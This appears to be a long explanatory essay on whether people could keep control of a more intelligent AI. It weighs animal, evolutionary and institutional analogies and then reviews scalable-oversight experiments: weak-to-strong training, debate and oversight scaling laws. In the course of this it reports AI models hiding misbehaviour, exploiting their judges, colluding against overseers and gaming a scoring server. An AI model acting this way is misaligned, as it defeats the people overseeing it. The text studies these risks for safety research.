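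Intelligence must be part of why the fate of gorillas depends on people, since gorillas are much stronger than we are. But Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so a gap in intelligence isn't enough on its own to give one species control over another.

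Chimpanzees have gained little from being more intelligent than mice, but this is less reassuring about AI than it sounds. A species may gain power over others only once it can invent tools, make long plans and cooperate in large groups, and chimpanzees never reached that point. AI systems already write software and plan projects, so they would be on the human side of such a threshold.

Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference, that nobody steered human evolution. The human and gorilla lines separated between 8.5 and 12 million years ago, according to the NIH, and no ape could have foreseen the result, chosen what humans would want or stopped the process. Edoardo Campanella makes the same contrast in the Taipei Times, writing that people risk creating a machine that outsmarts them by design, not by accident, so its future is in their hands. This advantage answers the safeguards premise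 only to the extent that developers can choose an AI's aims. But it clearly could change the result, so the gorilla comparison fails Hesse's test as an argument that people *will* lose control.

### Ants under a building site

The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humans to ants in his 2015 answers to readers' questions, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. He wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence", and gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but will flood an anthill if the project requires it.

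Hawking's anthill example supports a narrower conclusion than Russell's. It explains how a powerful party can do great harm without hostility, as a side effect of wanting something else. That makes it a good answer to people who think a dangerous AI would need to feel anger or a lust for power. It doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to people, and even builders are not always indifferent to animals. In England, a developer who finds great crested newts on a site needs a licence to disturb them and often has to pay to move them to a new pond.

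People also use ants to argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to bargain with humans, since humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who led the large surveys of AI researchers, thinks humans don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or promise to pay them, not because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. Grace estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, much less than a human cleaner charges. If people could offer a colony a plate of honey to leave the kitchen, both sides would gain.

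People can't talk to ants, which is an obstacle to trading with them, but an AI can talk to people. Grace admits that the comparison is also too favorable to people, because ants can do things people can't, whereas people may eventually have no skill that an AI lacks. They could still offer to stay out of its way. Grace's argument is a reason to think extermination less likely, but being able to trade with an AI doesn't mean people could correct or stop it.

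### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton's version of the argument has probably reached the most people. Conley reports that Hinton asked on BBC radio in December 2024 how many examples there are of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". He could think of hardly any besides a mother and her baby, and said it had taken a lot of evolution for the baby to be able to control the mother.

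By the strict definition of control, though, the baby influences its mother but doesn't control her. Its crying is hard to ignore, but it can't make her respond if she decides not to, and it can't dismiss her.

The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974 why mothers don't simply obey. A mother shares half her genes with each of her children, so natural selection favours giving extra care to one child as long as the gain in its chance of survival, *b*, exceeds the loss to its later siblings, *c*. The child shares all its genes with itself and only half with a full sibling, so selection favours demanding care for longer:

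the mother should give care while b > c

the child should demand care while b > c/2

Hinton's one exception to his rule, a baby controlling its mother, isn't really an exception, because the mother is the more intelligent party and usually decides when their interests conflict. Suppose another month of breastfeeding would raise a baby's chance of survival by 2 percentage points and lower a later full sibling's by 3. In evolutionary terms, the baby should demand the milk, because it shares half its genes with the sibling and so the sibling's loss counts as only 1.5 points to it. The mother is equally related to both children, so she should refuse. Mothers do wean babies who are still crying for milk.

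The infant comparison is a better example of being well looked after by someone more intelligent, and Hinton has increasingly used it that way. In August 2025 he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." TechCentral.ie reports that he has also said people need AI mothers, not AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". Its writer objects that the metaphor is sexist, since it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. The objection to the wording is fair, but Hinton could make the same proposal about fathers or nurses.

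People who can't fire an AI have lost control of it, however kind it is, and Hinton seems to accept this. In August 2026 he told CNN that he doesn't believe people can keep control of superintelligent AI just by outthinking it. He said they have to make it care about them more than about itself, and that they might manage this "because we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He proposes that people use their control while they have it so that they can survive losing it.

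Maternal care exists because mothers share genes with their children, as Trivers's inequality assumes. An AI would have no such tie to people, so developers would have to train it to care about them. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on a 2026 interview, argues that this would fail because an AI would work out for itself that it needs to survive, while caring about people would be only a preference from training. On this view, the AI would choose survival whenever the two conflicted.

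This objection gets the order of goals wrong. An AI whose main goal is that people do well has a reason to survive only as far as its survival helps them, and it should accept shutdown if that is better for them. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child similarly puts the child's life above her own. The objection holds if the AI also has other goals or if training produced only a good imitation of care, and at present nobody can reliably tell whether either is the case.

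The comparison with infants also has a problem of scale. Some mothers neglect or abandon their babies despite millions of years of selection, and humanity survives because each failure affects only one family. A single AI system that looked after everyone would have to be much more reliable than mothers are.

### Pets and livestock

People also look after animals that are not related to them. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who expects AI to be "more like our favorite domesticated species, the dog" than like a conqueror. People shaped the temperament of dogs over thousands of years, mostly by choosing which ones to breed, and they could get rid of any that bit. Dogs are good evidence that a designer can produce a friendly creature without understanding its brain.

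But the breeders were far more intelligent than the dogs, so a dog could not pretend to be tame until it had a chance to take over. The comparison supports confidence in AI that is less capable than its developers, but not in superintelligence, which would be more capable than they are.

If people are the pets and AI is the owner, the more intelligent party has control, as the argument predicts. Many pets live longer and more comfortably than they would in the wild, but their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and sometimes when they die. A creature can therefore do well without control, but only if its owner wants it to.

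Livestock show the danger of relying on being useful. Chickens are useful to humans and outnumber every other bird, with more than 25 billion alive, but nobody would want their lives. American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War but only about 3 million by 1960, although horses had not become any worse at pulling things. Suppose a horse does $10 of work a day and costs $6 to feed. If a tractor can do the same work for $5, the owner stops keeping horses, even though they still work willingly and understand their orders. The ability to communicate, which Grace points to, doesn't protect a party whose work is worth less than its upkeep. Unlike horses, people own property and make laws, so they can arrange to live on something other than wages if they keep enough power to enforce the arrangement.

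### Evolution and contraception

The comparison with evolution differs from the others because natural selection has no intelligence. People who use it treat selection as the designer and humans as the product. For millions of years, genes spread if they helped their carriers leave descendants, yet people use contraception. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable.

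People evolved desires that used to lead to descendants, such as the desire for sex, rather than the aim of having as many descendants as possible. Contraception let them keep pursuing those desires without having children. Developers also reward results without writing aims into a model directly, which is how the agent trained to open chests learned to pursue the keys instead.

This comparison passes the causal test better than the gorilla comparison, because the shared feature helps explain the result in the familiar case. Carlsmith stresses how much control developers have, but he also finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering".

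The differences between evolution and AI training favour developers. Natural selection has no way to detect errors, and it works one generation at a time. The contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960, so selection has had just two or three generations to respond to it. A company that sees a model misbehave in a new situation can add that situation to its training within weeks. But the company has to see the misbehaviour first, and a model that understands its situation might hide it, which our ancestors had no reason to do. Evolution is good evidence that rewarding results can produce unintended aims, but much weaker evidence that developers could not find and correct them.

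### Viruses, slavery and oppression

On 3 January 2025, the Guardian printed two replies to Hinton's radio remark. Withers and Burt (2025), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, thought he had overlooked obvious examples. Rachel Withers wanted people to be realistic about how little they control, and George Burt discussed slavery and political oppression.

Viruses have no intelligence, yet people have not mastered them. They can kill millions of people and close schools around the world. The rabies virus even changes its host's behavior, making an infected dog more likely to bite. But the virus can't direct the dog to a particular target or make it stop biting, so this is also influence and not control. Viruses do show that something without intelligence can badly harm a more intelligent species. A superintelligence may therefore not be invulnerable, but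 this gives people no method for governing one.

Slavery and oppression are cases of real control. Slaveholders could direct, punish and sell people regardless of their wishes. They had weapons, laws and organisation, but were not more intelligent than the people they enslaved. Many of them made it a crime to teach an enslaved person to read. Dictators have also imprisoned physicists and poets who were cleverer than they were.

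These cases show that the more intelligent party does not always rule. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that "Whoever is more intelligent will be in control", which is false of people. But differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and gorillas, and a dictator's police are on average about as intelligent as his prisoners. Hinton has sometimes worded his question to allow for this. In a version that LBC quotes, he asks about things controlled by "*much* less intelligent things" (emphasis added), which excludes the case of a clever prisoner.

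Control by force has sometimes failed even without a gap in intelligence. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. They rebelled in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them and founded Haiti in 1804. The colonists had kept control for about a century with a large advantage in weapons, which suggests that barriers can work for a long time but may eventually fail.

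### States and companies

The most useful counterexamples are states and large companies, which people built themselves. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, argues that Hinton is wrong because humanity already governs things with superhuman abilities. A state or a large company has more knowledge and skill than any of its members and can do enormous damage, for instance by starting a war. Yet people have guided these institutions, imperfectly, mostly to their own benefit.

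Organisations are the only other case in the table in which the less capable side deliberately makes the more capable one and can talk to it afterwards. An organisation can do more than any one person, but mainly because it has more people. An aircraft manufacturer can build a jet that no engineer could build alone, but it doesn't necessarily have better ideas than its best engineer. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position and voted on each move. Organisations are therefore a fair model for many copies of a good AI worker, but a poor one for an AI that thinks better than any person.

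States and companies are also made of people. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit companies and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a wholly non-human company. Hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, but their plan depended on soldiers who proved unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 12%. If those posts are held by 20 copies of one AI that has the same 10% chance of refusing and the copies always decide alike, the chance is 90%. A government that replaced its officials with AI would lose this protection even if its laws stayed the same.

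Bowkis points out that a few individuals usually control a powerful body by getting another to restrain it, as when states impose sanctions or the European Union regulates social media companies. A regulator with lawyers and the power to issue fines may be a match for a company that no citizen could outwit. Bowkis concludes that people should set similarly capable AI systems against each other.

Yampolskiy objects that if it takes a superintelligence to control a superintelligence, another must control that one, and so on without end. Constitutions partly avoid this problem by arranging the checks in a circle, so that courts restrain ministers, ministers command the police, and voters can remove the ministers. This works as long as the parts don't conspire. AI systems with the same training may find it easier to cooperate against their overseers than judges and ministers would, since judges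 and ministers have separate careers and often dislike each other.

### Brains or culture?

One premise of the gorilla argument is that humans dominate other species because individual humans are more intelligent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks the main cause is culture, the stock of knowledge and techniques that people learn from others and add to over many generations. In one experiment he discusses, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from a demonstration.

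Henrich also describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills were intelligent men, but they did not know how the Yandruwandha people prepared a fern called nardoo to make it safe. They died at Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861 after eating it without that preparation. Carlsmith draws on Henrich to suggest that a single human without help or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

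The timing supports Henrich. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time gorillas seem to have been in little danger from it. In the last few centuries people acquired guns, roads and chainsaws, but their brains did not suddenly improve.

If Henrich is right, individual intelligence explains less of human power than Russell's argument suggests, and an AI without access to tools, records and other agents might be as helpless as a lost explorer. But AI companies train models on a large part of everything people have written, so a new model starts with human culture, and its copies can pass on what they learn directly. Henrich's theory is therefore as much a reason to fear AI as a reason for calm, though the reason for fear is different from Russell's. People would still be better placed than gorillas, who can't read human books, because people can study what an AI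 discovers and use some of it, including to guard against the AI.

### Choosing the cases

Animal comparisons can support opposite conclusions, depending on which animals are chosen. Sceptics discussed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* point out that wasps are more aggressive than baleen whales, even though the whales are more intelligent. The survey calls this cherry-picking and replies that it doesn't show intelligent beings can't be dangerous. That is correct, but the gorilla argument is open to the same charge, because ravens and octopuses are also clever and don't rule over other species.

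*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive, because it brings dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though the paper accepts that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction. These examples offer little reassurance about human control of AI, because a species that can destroy itself with nuclear weapons has also gained a great deal of power over everything else.

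Defenders can reply that they never meant the cases as a sample. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, distinguishes between the arguments pessimists give. In six chains of reasoning, four speakers argued from a gap in intelligence to loss of control. In fourteen, twelve speakers relied on an AI having the wrong goals. This longer argument does not need the comparison with gorillas, which only illustrates it.

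### Possibility and probability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy can make a conclusion probable to some degree, or it can show that the conclusion deserves serious investigation. When Charles Darwin compared natural selection with animal breeding, he mostly wanted to show that his hypothesis deserved investigation. He wrote that the comparison made it probable only "in some very slight degree", and then asked whether the hypothesis could explain the facts.

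The gorilla comparison is enough for this more modest purpose. It shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no malice, so the idea is not absurd. The comparison with evolution offers an explanation of how the conflict could arise, and the one with states shows that people can partly govern something more capable than any individual.

These comparisons don't give a probability that humans would lose control to a more intelligent AI. The share of cases in which the more intelligent side prevailed depends on which cases are counted. It is high if cattle, sheep, pigs and chickens count as four cases, and low if every government that left office after losing an election counts as one. There is no rule for choosing between these counts, because different features decided the outcome in different cases.

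Yampolskiy says there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. But no animal has ever designed a more intelligent creature, tested it thousands of times and retrained it when it misbehaved, so there are no examples of that approach failing either. With no earlier attempts to count, Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a one-half chance of success, but that figure reflects only the lack of data. A better estimate requires experiments in which a weaker supervisor oversees a stronger AI, to measure how often the oversight fails.

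## Experiments in which a weaker supervisor trains or judges a stronger model

Researchers can't yet test how well people would supervise an AI that surpasses them at nearly everything, so they test a smaller version of the problem. A weak model, or a person who isn't an expert, stands in for humanity, and a more capable model stands in for the superhuman AI. The researchers know the right answers even though the supervisor doesn't, so they can measure how well the supervision works. These experiments test part of the premise that no safeguard will work.

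Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer test questions after chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. But they could still improve on the model's answers, which may not be possible once a model is far more capable than they are.

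### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a model. They worked at OpenAI with relatives of GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task.
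2. The supervisor answered new questions, and they trained a stronger model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach, called the ceiling.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

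If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 60%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

A student model can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal in its initial training, so the supervisor's answers only need to show it which task to do. The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. If it mislabels one film review in five at random, no simple rule reproduces the mistakes, so the easiest pattern to learn is the correct one. But if it mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn to do the same. In early tests with artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

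| Task | PGR with plain training | With the best method for that task |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the weakest supervisor | Nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Above 40% across some small gaps, near zero with the weakest supervisors | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

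Burns and colleagues found that stronger models beat their weaker supervisors in almost every setting, but gained least when predicting human preferences, the task closest to real supervision. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

The improvement to nearly 80% on language tasks came from also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. This helps when the student's confident answers are right, as they usually were on these tasks. But it is an awkward way to keep control, because the student improves by departing from its supervisor's answers, and on a question about what people want, the supervisor's answer might be the right one.

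When the gap between supervisor and student was large, longer training could also reduce the student's accuracy. The student first learned the task and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes, so its accuracy peaked before the end of a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. However, the researchers could find the peak only by checking the correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond human understanding.

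### Follow-up work

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the stronger model's errors and traces the method's main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated. In a well-calibrated supervisor, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

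*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports experiments in which the student's training images differed from those the supervisor had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. This is a bad sign for human supervision of superhuman AI, because people would often have to judge work unlike anything they had seen.

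*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much better result, obtained by nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 23%. The nine agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

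The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code for the best method. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but made results on code worse. The 97% result came from two small models. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

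The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, which no supervisor of a superhuman AI could do. The supervision within each attempt was weak, but the agents used the scores to choose between attempts. Some raised their scores without using the weak supervisor at all, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The 97% is good evidence that weak labels can draw out a strong model's ability once someone has found the right method, but much weaker evidence that people could find that method without access to the correct answers.

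### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be hard to defend against an opponent able to expose it. Experimenters usually compare debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge questions it.

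Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested all three on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped mainly when the questions were about a text that only the debaters could read. Even then, judges did better if they read the text themselves. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it. These last results are probably the more relevant ones, because a superhuman AI would have an advantage in reasoning as well as in access to information.

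Debate was more useful when the strong model could choose which answer to defend. When it chose a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in a debate than in a consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers in debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved programming and logic problems and another criticised the solutions, using five pairs of strong and weak models. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of merely summarising it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, debate needs a gap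 in ability between critic and judge that is large enough for the critic to add something and small enough for the judge to check it.

The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse.

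People may be better judges of debates than weak models are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

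| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly moved people toward the right answers, but it didn't make them reliable. People who dropped their earlier beliefs and guessed at random would be right half the time, so more than half of the rise from 41% to 58% could come from debate merely making people doubt false beliefs. With about 100 people in each experiment, 58% is also too close to 50% to rule out luck. The group vote is more encouraging because 65% is further from chance.

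### Debate as a training method

In all these debate experiments, the models had finished training before the debates began. Supervision is harder during training, because a model that practises against a judge thousands of times can learn what the judge gets wrong.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. In debate training, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

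This 45% isn't comparable with the figures from weak-to-strong training, which are measured from the supervisor's own score. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, and measured from that baseline, the PGR was 76% with debate and 56% without it. The gain in peak accuracy was therefore modest. It matters more that the judge stayed accurate as training continued, because without correct answers to check against, nobody would know when to stop training.

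Debate worked only after the researchers limited the criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every time, because long arguments swayed the judge too easily. The researchers think that training with debate would probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

When they weakened the judge further, a round in which the model answered its critic largely made up for the weakness. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from such rounds, but they didn't train their models through debate.

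### How success changes with the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested many pairs of models to estimate how a supervisor's success changes as its opponent becomes more capable. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and measured skill at supervising, or at defeating supervision, in four games. Both measures use Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess.

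They expect that a model below some level of general ability can't play a given game at all. Above that level, they expect its skill to rise with ability until it plays perfectly and more intelligence no longer helps, as at noughts and crosses. The supervisor and its opponent each have their own line relating general ability to skill, and the difference in skill determines who is likely to win.

The opponent's slope therefore determines how fast a given supervisor's chance of winning falls as the gap grows. Suppose the two start with equal skill and the opponent then gains 400 points of general ability. If its skill rises one for one, the supervisor's chance of winning drops from 50% to 9%. If its skill rises half as fast, the chance drops to 24%. If its skill doesn't rise, the chance stays at 50%.

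On the main set of debate questions, the debaters' skill stayed about level as their general ability increased, while the judges' skill rose, which is what a supervisor would want. In a game about finding faults hidden in computer code, however, the opponent's skill rose faster than the supervisor's.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of success across a gap of 400 points when supervision proceeds in stages, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. With the best number of stages, the chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Most of debate's apparent lead arises because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

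Supervision in stages can help if the supervisor has an advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose the advantage is 400 points of skill, each side's skill rises one point for every point of general ability, and the AI is 800 points ahead in general ability. Supervision in a single step then succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail. Without the advantage, adding steps makes success less likely.

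These games are simplified, and researchers told the models to play the opponent, so the results don't measure how a system with its own reasons to resist would behave. Evidence from real models is also discouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

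### From small gaps to large ones

Developers might never need a supervisor to oversee a much stronger model. Kenton and colleagues note that each generation of models could judge the next, in which case experiments with models of similar ability are a realistic guide. People would still have to check the first judge, and mistakes could build up along the chain. Burns and colleagues tested such a chain and found that it helped on chess puzzles but gave only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting human preferences.

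A larger gap between supervisor and student doesn't always make supervision worse. On the language tasks, stronger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap and copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but on chess puzzles the share recovered fell as students became stronger. Because the direction of the trend depends on the task, extending it to superhuman AI would be risky even if human supervisors were just like weak models.

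These experiments differ from human supervision of a superhuman AI in ways that could matter a great deal. The weak and strong models usually have similar designs and training data, so they may represent a task in similar ways, while a person and a superhuman AI might not. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answers its human supervisor expects, including mistaken ones, more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate a smaller model.

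Their second warning is that GPT-4 had probably seen people discuss many of the test tasks during its initial training, so weak labels only had to bring out familiar knowledge. No human text demonstrates superhuman work, and knowledge that a model developed in some other way may be harder to bring out. They found one partial counterexample, a vision model that had never seen labelled images but learned to classify images much better than the weak model that supervised it.

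People also have advantages over weak models. They can take weeks over an important decision, consult specialists and run experiments. Carro's participants could do none of this and still gained from debate, while most of the weaker models did not.

The experiments provide less evidence about an AI whose aims conflict with its supervisor's. In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to give wrong answers, and it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test, since a written instruction is easier to override than an aim the model has learned. A high PGR shows that a supervisor can get good work from a stronger model, but the supervisor might still be unable to stop a model that resisted.

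These results refute the claim that a weaker supervisor can never get a model to perform better than the supervisor does, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how often people would succeed at supervising superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues suggest a test closer to that situation, in which third graders, about eight years old, would supervise the strongest available models. This would test a gap between people and AI, while adults could still check many of the answers.
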